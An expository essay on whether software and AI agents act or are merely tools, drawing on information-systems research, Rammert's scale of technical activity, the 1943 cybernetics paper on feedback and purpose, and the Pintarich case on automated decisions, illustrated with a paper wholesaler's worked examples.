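# Artificial agency in information systems and the difference between tools and agents

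## The view of IT as a passive tool and the claim that it acts

An information system is the combination of software, data, people and procedures that an organisation uses to collect, process and act on information. A payroll office, for example, is a small information system made up of the program that calculates wages, the staff records, the clerks and the rule that a manager must approve overtime. Information technology (IT) is only the technical part. Researchers in information systems, an academic field based mostly in business schools, call a single piece of that technology an IT artifact, whether it is hardware, software or both.

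For most of the field's history, information-systems researchers treated the IT artifact as a tool, something that has effects only when a person uses it. But since the 1940s, some scientists and engineers have claimed that certain machines pursue goals. More recently, some information-systems researchers and philosophers have extended this claim to software that makes decisions or takes over whole tasks, arguing that such software acts.

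Whether "such systems" act depends largely on whether the phrase means the information system or the artifact. An information system includes people, who act, so it is easy to grant that the whole acts. *Going Back to Basics in Design Science* (Lee, Thomas and Baskerville, 2015) separates the two so sharply that, on its account, an information system need not contain any IT. Its example is a pair of coal-mining sites that the social scientists Emery and Trist described in 1969. Both sites had the same technology and number of workers, but at one each miner kept to a single task, while at the other the miners shared responsibility for the whole job. The second site produced significantly more coal at lower cost, a difference that cannot be due to the machinery.

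The meaning of "IT artifact" has also changed. Alter (2015), in *The Concept of “IT Artifact” Has Outlived Its Usefulness*, traces how later writers broadened the term from hardware and software to assemblages of people and technology. An artifact that includes people obviously acts, so the claim that IT acts is worth arguing about only for the hardware and software by themselves.

### What it means to call software a tool

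Lee and colleagues define a technology artifact as a tool that people make to solve a problem or serve a purpose of their own. This is the usual instrumental view of technology, in which the user sets the goal, the software is passive until used, and whatever follows is the user's doing. In *Where the action is*, the sociologist Rammert (2008) illustrates this kind of use with a hammer. Its long shaft and heavy head fix what it can do, so the carpenter builds it into his own action. He doesn't choose from a menu or conduct a dialogue with it, and it surprises him only if it breaks or he is incompetent.

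How far does this description reach? Suppose a wholesaler of office paper runs four systems.

A spreadsheet that computes an order quantity is a simple example of a passive tool. A purchasing clerk enters the stock she wants to hold, the stock on the shelves and the stock in transit, and a formula subtracts the last two from the first. With a target of 500 boxes, 180 on the shelves and 100 in transit, the result is 220. The supplier receives no order unless the clerk sends one, and she may well order 300 instead because she has heard that a strike is coming.

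The wholesaler also has a program that reorders stock by itself. It does the same subtraction, but it reads the figures from the warehouse records every night and sends the order when stock falls below a set threshold. A manager chose the threshold and the target, but nobody looks at the individual orders.

A third system grants or refuses customers credit on their purchases. It converts a customer's payment history and accounts into a score and compares the score with a cut-off. No employee judges individual cases, and a customer below the cut-off must pay in advance or go elsewhere.

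Finally, an AI agent runs the firm's purchasing. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. The firm instructs the agent to keep the warehouse supplied as cheaply as possible within a monthly budget. The agent reads sales forecasts, writes to suppliers, compares their offers, places orders and changes its plan when a delivery fails, all without following a sequence of steps that someone wrote beforehand.

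The instrumental view fits the spreadsheet exactly. A defender can extend it to the other three systems by arguing that the firm chose the ends and switched the systems on, and so has been using them ever since, even when no one is in the office. This argument is consistent, but it stretches "use" to cover both a clerk who considers each order and a manager who set a threshold two years ago and has since retired.

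### How the tool view shaped research

*Desperately Seeking the “IT” in IT Research* (Orlikowski and Iacono, 2001) is the best-known study of how information systems researchers viewed IT. It reviewed ten years of *Information Systems Research*, one of the field's leading journals, and concluded that the IT artifact "tends to disappear from view". Researchers wrote about the organisation around the technology, or about its effects, and took the technology for granted.

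Orlikowski and Iacono surveyed 177 articles from 1990 to 1999, according to *Re-examining the Status of "IT" in IT Research* (Akhlaghpour, Wu and colleagues, 2009). They found fourteen conceptions of technology and grouped them under five views, which *IT Artifacts and the State of IS Research* (Zhang, Scialdone and Ku, 2011) defines. In the nominal view, technology appears in name only. The computational view is about algorithms and models. In the proxy view, researchers measure something that stands in for the technology, such as users' opinions of it, its spread or its cost. The ensemble view covers both the technology and the projects and social structures around it.

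Under the tool view, a researcher may treat IT as a substitute for labour, a means of raising people's productivity, a way to process information, or something that alters social relations. A study of the reordering program as a substitute for labour would count the clerks it replaced, while a study of productivity would measure how many more orders each remaining clerk handled. Both would treat the program as a fixed input and ignore how it works inside. Orlikowski and Iacono identified this assumption across the tool view. Researchers assume that the artifact does what its designers expect, that it stays the same, and that research can concentrate on what changes around it.

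Explicit tool studies made up 20.3 per cent of the articles, according to a student summary of the survey (Asmoro, 2006), compared with 24.8 per cent for the nominal view, 24.3 for the computational, 18.1 for the proxy and 12.5 for the ensemble. The summary is a weak source, though its computational and ensemble figures match those that Akhlaghpour and colleagues report. Many studies outside the tool category also treated the artifact as passive. In a proxy study of whether employees find a system useful and intend to use it, for example, only the employees are active.

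Akhlaghpour and colleagues repeated the exercise on 212 articles from three journals for 2006 to 2008. They found that the share representing technology through users' perceptions had risen from 4.5 to 16.8 per cent, while the nominal view had grown to 29.6 per cent and the ensemble view had fallen to about 10 per cent. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the two coders, working independently, agreed on only 66 per cent of articles in the first round and settled most of the rest by discussion.

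Orlikowski and Iacono should not be counted as supporters of artificial agency. They complained that researchers neglected the IT artifact, not that researchers mistook an active thing for a passive one. Alter quotes them as proposing instead, among other premises, that IT artifacts "emerge from ongoing social and economic practices" and that they change over time. Both premises are true of a spreadsheet, which people design and keep altering.

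### The opposing claim

Critics of the view that IT is a passive tool make different claims, some of them much weaker than the claim that software acts.

The most modest version of the claim that IT acts is that technology steers its users. In *Reopening the Black Box of Technology Artifacts and Human Agency*, Kallinikos (2002) argues against colleagues who held that people can reshape almost any technology through the way they use it. He points out that a word processor breaks writing into chains of small procedures, even for a writer who ignores half its functions. He also challenges the idea that a tool has a purpose somebody set, since word processing developed through decades of contributions by many designers and doesn't reflect a single set of intentions. Both points seem right, but neither makes the word processor an agent, any more than a staircase is one because it makes people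 climb in steps.

A more radical version denies that the social and the technical are separate things that can be compared. *Sociomateriality* (Orlikowski and Scott, 2008) treats them as inseparable and challenges the separation of technology, work and organisation. Rammert also studies people and technology together, but he keeps them distinct. His example is a flight taking two hundred tourists to Tenerife. The pilot flies them there, but so do the flight controllers, the airline that planned the route and the autopilot that corrects height and direction for most of the journey. He concludes that the unit that acts is the whole constellation of people, machines and programs. One can accept this and still doubt that every part of the constellation acts. Rammert argues that calling the wings and engines agents explains nothing, and that the word starts to be useful only with the programs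 that monitor, plan and correct.

The strongest version of the claim that IT acts is about the artifact alone. Baird and Maruping, in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, hold that "agentic" artifacts no longer wait for a user and can take on tasks with unclear requirements. Demetis and Lee reverse the usual relation, so that technology uses people. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, contrast an analytical program that runs only when a person starts it with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that generates or changes code as it follows a software engineer's work. They treat agency as a matter of degree and concede that the goals of present systems still come mostly from outside the systems.

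### Five senses of "agency"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "agency", which has at least five different meanings in this debate. Evidence for agency in one sense is often not evidence for it in another.

An agent can be simply anything that makes a causal difference. Frost that bursts a pipe is an agent in this sense, as is a bleaching agent in chemistry. Rammert calls this level causality and observes that a cash machine and a bank clerk are equal at this level, since both hand over the money. The hammer and all four of the wholesaler's systems also qualify.

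Pursuing a goal takes more than acting. A cat stalking a bird changes course when the bird hops sideways, and its movements make sense only in light of its goal of catching the bird. Researchers can investigate whether the reordering program pursues a full warehouse in the same way without first deciding whether programs have minds.

Philosophers have usually used "agency" to mean acting for reasons. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, and she can give that reason if asked. Wissuchek and Zschech set this sense aside. They call it human-centric, regard talk of intentions in software as speculative, and adopt a less demanding definition that they can apply to observable behaviour. That is a reasonable choice for classifying products, but it means their results cannot show that any AI system acts for reasons.

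An estate agent who sells a house acts on the owner's behalf. The owner, whom economists and lawyers call the principal, sets the general aim, and the agent is free to choose the steps. Rammert notes that programmers took the idea of "software agents" from this social model. The wholesaler's purchasing agent fits the model fairly well, but the spreadsheet does not fit it at all, because the clerk leaves it no steps to choose.

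Moral answerability, the last of these, requires more than having reasons. A driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist owes an explanation and deserves blame. A three-year-old who lets go of a pram on a slope also has reasons of a sort, but nobody holds her to account in the same way.

A shift from one sense of agency to another is easy to miss. Baird and Maruping write that agentic artifacts can "assume responsibility for tasks". This could mean that a firm assigns the task to the software, which then acts on the firm's behalf, as in the wholesaler's purchasing. It could also mean that the software is to blame when the paper runs out, which is a far larger claim that skill at purchasing would not establish.

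### Rammert's scale of technical activity

Rammert ranks devices on a five-level scale by how much they do on their own, instead of asking whether each is a tool or an agent. His example is a brake, which can be at any level depending on its equipment.

| Level | What the device does | Rammert's examples | The brake at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer, punched card | A simple mechanical brake |
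| Semi-active | Performs one aspect of the work by itself | Machine tool, record player | A brake with a small motor |
| Reactive | Adjusts itself through a feedback loop | Adaptive heating system | A brake with a measuring instrument that feeds back to it |
| Proactive | Starts its own programs | Stability control in a car | A high-speed train's brake that monitors conditions and starts braking itself |
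| Cooperative | Coordinates with other devices | Mobile robots, smart home | Brakes at different wheels that exchange signals |

The spreadsheet is semi-active at most, because it recalculates when a number changes. The reordering program is reactive, because each delivery changes the stock figure that determines the next order. One could also call it proactive, because it starts every night without a prompt. Rammert admits that a device's classification depends on how precisely one describes it. The AI agent is proactive and becomes cooperative once it bargains with suppliers' software.

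Rammert's scale measures activity, so a device with great power over people can still rank low. The credit system does nothing until an application arrives, and in the simple form described here it gets no information about whether the customers it refused would have paid. It therefore ranks near the bottom, next to the record player, even though it can do a customer more harm than the reordering program can.

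Rammert thinks the vocabulary of agency adds no insight at the lowest "two or even three levels" of the scale, where the language of mechanical operation is sufficient. It becomes worthwhile when parts of a system can behave in more than one way, respond to their surroundings and look for new information before selecting what to do. This criterion concerns when it is useful for a sociologist to describe a device as acting, and leaves open whether the device has reasons. Rammert says a chess program cannot literally intend to win.

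His hesitation over the third level concerns what engineers call cybernetic systems. A cybernetic system steers itself by feedback, using information about its results to adjust what it does next. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s. Rammert considers such feedback loops only a small departure from plain mechanism, whereas Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in 1943 that feedback is enough to give a machine a purpose.

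## Feedback, and how a machine comes to pursue a goal

The 1943 argument grew out of war work on anti-aircraft guns. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, were trying to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Engineers already had machines that worked this way, such as the steam-engine governor and the household thermostat. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth took the new step of applying the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

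### The 1943 classification of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) study an object only through its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it, and its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings. They leave its inner structure to a separate kind of study. They define behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. Since that covers nearly everything that happens, they divide behaviour into narrower classes.

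"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. In active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy of its output, while in passive behaviour the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown ball. A soaring bird also counts as passive because the energy it steers by stays in the air. This sense of "passive" differs from the one in "passive tool". The computer that runs the purchasing clerk's spreadsheet is a passive tool, but its behaviour is active in the 1943 sense because it draws its power from the mains and not from her keystrokes.

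Active behaviour may be purposeful or random. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as aiming at a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they defend the concept of purpose with an example from physiology. A person who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses to bring the glass there, but not which muscles contract or in what order. This is a good reason to believe that people have purposes, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a machine has them.

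Rosenblueth and colleagues use examples to distinguish machines that have a purpose from those that do not. A roulette wheel has none, since its makers designed it to favour no result. A clock was made for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands move toward no final condition. A gun may serve its owner's purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, because its owner can just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose that they call intrinsic, and they note that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this sort. The wholesaler's spreadsheet is like the gun, and the credit system seems to be too, since it refuses one customer and accepts the next without moving toward any final condition.

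Unlike the gun, the torpedo has feedback about its results. Feedback is positive when it adds to the original signal, as in some electrical amplifiers. It is negative when the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour and holds back output that would overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because something must at some point direct the behaviour toward the goal.

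They also list a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which looks like a contradiction. Their example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from its eyes to correct the movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they use "feedback" in two ways. The snake needs a signal from the frog to start the strike, while the torpedo receives signals all the way to its target. This reading is charitable, since a signal that only starts a movement carries no information about the movement's results. Only the continuous kind matters for the rest of their argument, and they reserve the word "teleological" for it.

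Finally, some behaviour under feedback is predictive and some is not. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the cat's behaviour first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. An animal's senses limit its ability to predict. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can learn from smell only how near it is to the source.

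### The reordering program in numbers

The wholesaler's reordering program is simple enough to work through. Suppose that the target is 500 boxes, the warehouse holds 300, and customers buy 20 a day. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the program orders every night and that each order arrives before the next night's count. The program orders a fixed fraction, k, of the shortage:

order = k × (target − stock)

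next stock = stock + k × (target − stock) − demand

With k = 0.5, the first order is half of 200, or 100 boxes. Customers take 20, so the next count is 380. The following counts are 420, 440 and 450, and the stock settles at 460 without reaching 500.

The shortage persists because the program orders only in response to it. If the shortage vanished, the program would stop ordering and the stock would start to fall again. The stock stops changing when each order equals a day's demand, that is, when k × (target − stock) = demand. The lasting shortage is therefore demand / k, which here is 20 / 0.5 = 40 boxes.

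A larger k shrinks the gap but can make the stock oscillate. The distance between the stock and its resting level is multiplied by (1 − k) every day. At k = 0.5 the distance halves each day, from 160 to 80 to 40. When k is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is between −1 and 0, so the stock overshoots its resting level in alternating directions, by less each day. At k = 2 the swings stay the same size, and above 2 they grow.

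| k | Stock on four successive nights | Where it settles | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300, 380, 420, 440 | 460 | 40 |
| 1 | 300, 480, 480, 480 | 480 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 300, 580, 440, 510 | about 487 | about 13 |
| 2.5 | 300, 780, 60, 1,140 | nowhere | none |

The last two rows assume that the supplier takes boxes back when the order is negative. If he refuses, the swings at k = 2.5 stay bounded, and the stock ends up moving between 480 and 510. Slow deliveries make the swings worse. If every order takes one day longer and the program ignores boxes in transit, the limit on k drops from 2 to 1, which is a good reason for the clerk's spreadsheet to subtract those boxes.

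Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same fault in a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it turns back even harder toward the light, overshoots further on the other side, and misses. They compare it with patients who have a diseased cerebellum. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, it swings more and more widely until the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in movement. According to Nahas, the idea began with the machine, when Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot in this way, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor. This is the best evidence in the paper that the same analysis can apply to machines and animals, because a known fault in machines led to a hypothesis about animals.

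If the warehouse record sticks at 300, the reordering program loses its feedback. It orders 100 boxes every night, and the real stock climbs by 80 a day, past 500, until someone notices. The formula and the target are the same as before, and the program lacks only information about the effect of its orders.

Tonight's order depends only on tonight's record and on a target that the program already stores, so the calculation also removes an old worry about teleology, the explanation of things by their ends. Scientists distrusted teleology because an end lies in the future, and a future event can't cause a present one. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* divides the idea of a final cause in two and links the part that breaks no scientific rule to the negative feedback loop. Rosenblueth and colleagues went further and declared purpose independent of causality. Nahas finds this unnecessarily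 radical, and the warehouse example supports his view, since the stock recovers only because the orders cause deliveries.

### Who closes the loop

The clerk could instead do the ordering from her spreadsheet, with the same target and the same k. She reads the stock, sees 100 in the cell and orders 100 boxes. She orders 60 the next day and 40 the day after. The stock goes from 300 to 380, 420 and 440 and settles at 460, exactly as before. Someone who saw only the deliveries and the shelves could not tell whether a clerk or a program had placed the orders.

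So the step from tool to goal-seeking machine lies in what closes the loop from stock to order and back, not in the arithmetic. With the spreadsheet, the clerk closes it, and if she falls ill, no orders go out and the warehouse is empty in fifteen days. The program places the orders itself, so the stock still settles at 460 after the manager who chose the target retires. People are still part of the loop, because they drive the lorry and unpack the boxes, but nobody has to decide whether to order.

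This fits the distinction between an information system and an IT artifact. The purchasing office as a whole pursued a stock level even when it ran on paper. Now, once someone has connected software to the records and the supplier, the software can keep pursuing that level without anyone's judgement. If "agency" means only the pursuit of a goal, there is a case for calling the reordering program an agent, but not the spreadsheet. Whether that case holds was disputed seven years after the paper appeared.

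### Does the definition let in too much?

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* published an attack by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that on the 1943 definition a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. His more damaging examples, which Nahas reports, concern purpose. By the definition, a roulette wheel acquires a purpose if someone adds a weight to it, because it then comes to rest in a definite place. So does a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, because it reaches a definite relation in time to another event.

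Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful. According to Nahas, they changed their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour and put the wheel and the compass needle in that category. This is consistent, but a concept of purpose that covers compass needles is of little use for deciding whether software acts.

They could have given a better answer about the clock by considering what happens when it is disturbed. If someone moves the broken clock's hands to three, the hands stay there. But if a thief takes 100 boxes from the warehouse, orders rise and the stock returns to 460. Requiring negative feedback, rather than only a final condition, therefore rules out the clock.

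It does not obviously rule out everything else. A tub might start with 200 litres of water, lose half its contents through a leak every night and gain 20 litres from a dripping tap every day. Its daily contents would be 200, 120, 80 and 60 litres, eventually settling at 40. These numbers are the same as the warehouse's daily shortages, and the tub would also return to 40 litres if someone poured in an extra bucket. Yet hardly anyone would call 40 litres the tub's goal.

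Unlike the tub, the program works from a record, which can be wrong. If the record shows 400 boxes when there are 300, the program orders 50 instead of 100. In the tub the water itself drives the leak, so there is no separate reading to be mistaken. This seems a good place to draw the line, but drawing it requires looking at how the correction comes about. Rosenblueth and Wiener had ruled this out in their reply, where they insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object's structure. Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against their definition, though a definition that mentions the mechanism can avoid it. Neither side pursued the point. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that the critics attacked the behaviourism and the word "teleological", while both camps took feedback itself more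 or less for granted.

### Is the purpose only in the eye of the observer?

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. The car may have a driver or mechanical sense organs and controls. They saw no important difference between the two cases when analysing the car's behaviour. An observer who sees a purpose in the first case has the same evidence of purpose in the second.

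The clerk and the program are a less dramatic version of the same example, and they show a weakness in it. The two match only as long as nothing unusual happens. When the clerk hears that a strike is coming, she orders 300 boxes, and a driver may brake when he recognises the man as his brother. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly answer that these are also differences in behaviour, and that a machine with more inputs could show them. If so, a brief match in behaviour supports much less than the example suggests.

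In his rejoinder Taylor conceded that he had criticised their idea of purpose without offering his own, and he then offered one. On his account, behaviour is purposeful when the thing behaving wants something and believes its behaviour will bring it about. This would exclude the driverless car, if the car has no wants or beliefs. It also changes the subject somewhat, from pursuing a goal to acting for reasons. Taylor made his condition easier to meet, perhaps more than he intended, by allowing tacit beliefs. When a man's chair collapses, for example, he had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If something can be believed without being thought about, it is harder to show that the program doesn't believe there are 300 boxes in the warehouse.

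There is a stronger reason for the doubt about observers than either side gave. The manager would say the program's goal is a stock level of 500, since that is the number she typed in. Under the 1943 definition, the goal is the final condition, which is 460. More observation won't settle the matter, because 0.5 × (500 − stock) equals 0.5 × (460 − stock) + 20. One programmer could aim at 500 and accept the gap, and another could aim at 460 and add 20 boxes for expected sales, but their programs would place identical orders at every stock level.

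Anyone can take boxes away and check that the program corrects the stock. Its behaviour does not show whether it is aiming at 500 or 460, so one has to read the code or ask the manager. If one asks the manager, Taylor is right that a human purpose is involved.

### Can a machine seek what does not exist?

The 1943 paper defines a goal by the behaving object's relation to some other object or event, and describes signals that come from the goal. But a person may search the house for a pin when there is none, and a pin that doesn't exist can't send signals. The example comes from the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, and Nahas connects it with a difficulty that Taylor later raised against cybernetics.

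Some goal-seeking depends on a real object. In 1915 the psychologist Edwin Holt imagined a creature with a light receptor on one side and a fin on the other. When light strikes the receptor, the fin flaps and the creature turns in a circle. With a second receptor and fin arranged the other way round, each turn corrects the last and the creature swims toward the light. It has no record of where it is going, so if the light goes out, it has nothing left to seek.

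The reordering program's target, by contrast, is a stored number. The warehouse may never have held 500 boxes, and the signal the program receives comes from the actual stock. A car's cruise control works the same way. As *The Things We Do* explains, when the driver presses a button at, for example, 65 miles an hour, that speed becomes the system's goal. If the paper mill closes, the program goes on ordering a product that no longer exists, much as the person goes on looking for the pin.

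This objection therefore defeats the 1943 wording but not the idea that a feedback machine can pursue a goal. Keeping that idea again requires looking inside the machine, because that is where the number is.

Taylor pointed out in a rejoinder that Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had reviewed virtually the same thesis more than thirty years earlier, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Perry was willing to call such devices self-adjusting, but he had a further doubt that none of the later answers addresses. On Nahas's account, he thought it means nothing to say that a thermostat responds for the sake of the result, because the device does not select the response as a means. Selection requires something that fails, tries another way and keeps what works.

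The wholesaler's AI agent at least resembles this, since it writes to a different supplier when a delivery fails. The reordering program responds to every shortage in the same way. If its supplier goes bankrupt, the stock falls by 20 boxes a day, and each night the program sends that supplier an order 10 boxes larger than the last.

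## How an automated decision is made

The wholesaler's credit system determines which customers may buy paper on credit, although it does not pursue a goal in the 1943 sense. An automated decision is an outcome that software determines without a human judging the individual case. Whether the system decides or only calculates depends on what counts as a decision, and courts in Australia and Europe have given answers that are hard to reconcile.

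### One application from data to delivery

Suppose a self-employed bookbinder wants to order paper from a wholesaler and pay in thirty days. The paper costs the wholesaler 1,000 euros and sells for 1,120, so the wholesaler earns 120 euros if she pays and loses 1,000 if she never does.

The system first looks up how long she has been a customer and how often she has paid late. It finds a three-year-old account with one late payment in the past year.

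From these data it estimates the risk of default, meaning the chance that she will not pay. The simplest method is to count. If 400 earlier customers had the same record and 32 of them never paid, her estimated risk is 32/400, or 8 per cent. Lenders call this kind of prediction scoring, which SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) describes as a statistical method. Commercial scores combine many more characteristics in a formula, because few past customers match a new one on all of them. Either way, the estimate describes people who resemble the bookbinder and does not establish whether she herself will pay.

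The threshold is the highest risk the firm will accept. If p is the risk of default, the average gain from giving credit is

(1 − p) × 120 − p × 1,000

Refusing her earns nothing, so credit is worthwhile when this sum is above zero, which is the case when

p < 120 / (120 + 1,000) = 10.7 per cent

If the chance that she won't pay is 8 per cent, the expected gain is 110.40 − 80 = 30.40 euros, so the system accepts her. Out of a hundred customers like her, the 92 who pay would bring in 11,040 euros and the 8 who don't would cost 8,000.

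Suppose a manager notices that lawyers charge the firm 500 euros for every unpaid bill. A default then costs 1,500 euros, and the threshold falls to 120/1,620, or 7.4 per cent. The bookbinder's order now has an expected value of 110.40 − 120, a loss of 9.60 euros, so the system refuses her even though nothing about her has changed.

Valuing a refusal at zero is also an assumption. A customer who is refused credit may pay in advance, and then the firm still earns its 120 euros. If half of the refused customers do so, a refusal is worth 60 euros on average, and granting credit has to be worth more than that. If a default again costs 1,000 euros, the threshold for the probability of default is 60/1,120, or 5.4 per cent.

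| What the firm assumes | Threshold | The bookbinder, at 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A default costs 1,000 euros, and refused customers buy nothing | 10.7 per cent | Accepted |
| A default costs 1,500 euros, and refused customers buy nothing | 7.4 per cent | Refused |
| A default costs 1,000 euros, and half of the refused customers pay in advance | 5.4 per cent | Refused |

Once the system has compared her risk with the threshold, it acts on the result. If it accepts her, it releases the paper from the warehouse and issues an invoice due in thirty days. If it refuses her, it holds the order and sends her a request for payment in advance.

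### What people fix and what the software settles

People have done much of the work before the bookbinder applies.

| Step | What people fixed in advance | What the software settles in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which records count and how far back they go | That she has one late payment |
| Risk | The method of estimating it | 8 per cent |
| Threshold | The gain, the cost of a default and the value of a refusal | Nothing |
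| Outcome | The rule that a risk above the threshold means refusal | Credit or no credit |
| Execution | The terms of credit and the software's access to the warehouse | The release or holding of her order |

The software has no discretion. Anyone who applied the rules to her record by hand would reach the same result, but nobody had done so beforehand. When the manager raised the cost of a default, he changed the outcome for every customer with a risk between 7.4 and 10.7 per cent, and he didn't need to know any of their names to do it.

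A defender of the tool view could answer that the manager decided about all of them at once, like a shopkeeper who hangs up a sign saying "No credit". But the shopkeeper knows what the sign means for each person who comes in. The manager knows his policy, but he would have to run the system to find out whom it refuses. He clearly decided on the policy, but it is much less clear that he decided the bookbinder's case.

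### Does a decision need a mental process?

Deciding involves more than a calculation such as dividing 32 by 400, and one natural view is that it also requires a mind that reaches a conclusion. The outcome of *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, depended on this view. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart discussed the debt with both men. He then typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that he had not read. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars and described this "payout figure" as including interest.

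Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money, and paid on time. The office later told him he still owed most of the interest. The officer said he had never meant to waive it and had believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much. Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest and that the office could not reverse the waiver.

All three appeal judges agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses that conclusion. The officer had reached a conclusion about giving Pintarich time to pay, but nobody had reached one about the interest, so the letter did not amount to a decision to waive it.

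The two judges took their test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. In that case the tribunal member had plainly made up his mind, and the court only had to decide whether his signed decision was final once he had handed it to the registry staff. The two judges admitted that the test might not suit every issue. They also accepted that the result might seem unfair, but they thought a letter would rarely differ in this way from what an official intended.

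Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether outsiders would take the act for a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without reading, missing the typist's mistake. A court order, too, remains a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. If officials could disown a letter by pointing to their private thoughts, nobody could rely on one. Pintarich's bank had relied on this letter when it lent him the money.

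Kerr also thought that software was making the majority's test obsolete. Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he said the expectation of a human mental process might become "an artefact of the past". For the same reason, he doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

Kerr seems right about the letter, because the person who receives it cannot inspect the official's mind. But the case is weaker evidence about automated decisions than his remarks suggest. The tax office's software only put an amount and a date into standard wording, so neither a person nor a program had considered whether Pintarich deserved a waiver. The credit system does assess the bookbinder's application, in a limited way. If a court required a process of assessment, but not a mental one, it could therefore hold that the letter was not a decision and that the rejection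 of her application is one.

Keeping that word means that, on a literal reading of the majority's test, nobody has decided to refuse the bookbinder credit, because the manager never considered her. Yet she still has no credit. Legislators can avoid this problem by assigning the result to someone. Kerr cites a 2011 Australian law on business names under which a computer program can make decisions that count as the agency's own. Such a law establishes whose decision it is without implying that the program has a mind.

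### Is it enough to select one option?

A less demanding view is that deciding means selecting one option among several. The judges in *Pintarich* discussed a case that supports this view, in which two organisers applied to hold polo tournaments on the same Australian beach on the same day and the local council gave one of them a permit. The court in that case held that the council had also decided to refuse the other, even though nobody had explicitly considered a refusal. Choosing one of two incompatible options rules out the other. However, people on the council had still chosen the winner, so the case shows only that a decision can cover more than its makers considered.

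Selection alone is too easy a test, since a coin-sorting machine passes it by sending each coin to one of several tubes, as does a spreadsheet cell that can show either "order" or "wait". A more demanding test would require a system to compare the consequences of each option.

Two versions of the credit program show the difference. The first compares the bookbinder's 8 per cent risk of not paying with a stored threshold of 10.7 per cent. The second calculates the expected gain from each order, 30.40 euros in her case, and compares it with zero, the gain from refusing. As long as all orders have the same cost and price, both versions accept the same customers. But if her next order costs 1,000 euros and sells for only 1,060, the expected gain is 55.20 − 80, a loss of 24.80 euros. The second version refuses this order, while the first accepts it because her risk is still below the stored threshold.

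In the program with the stored threshold, a manager weighed the options once for all customers. The other program weighs them for each customer, which makes it a better candidate for something that decides. But this still does not distinguish deciding from calculating. If the clerk copied the whole formula into her spreadsheet, it would weigh the same options and return "refuse". She could treat that result as advice and give the bookbinder credit anyway, because they have known each other for twenty years.

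### Does the effect make it a decision?

The credit system's result changes what the bookbinder can do, and she can't undo it by disagreeing. The spreadsheet's result has no such effect. On this view, the spreadsheet makes no decisions, but the reordering program does, since every order commits the firm to paying for paper. The AI agent also makes a decision when it accepts a supplier's offer.

A decision needs authority behind it as well as an effect. A power cut that wipes out the bookbinder's order also leaves her without paper, but nobody would call it a decision. Kerr's example is a dog catcher who issues a tax demand, which the recipient can safely ignore. Similarly, if the bookbinder's nephew ran a copy of the credit program at home and it printed "refused", nothing would follow. The same calculation has consequences at the wholesaler's because people there connected it to the warehouse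 and agreed to honour its results. Under this test, software can make decisions, but whether its results count as decisions depends on an arrangement between people.

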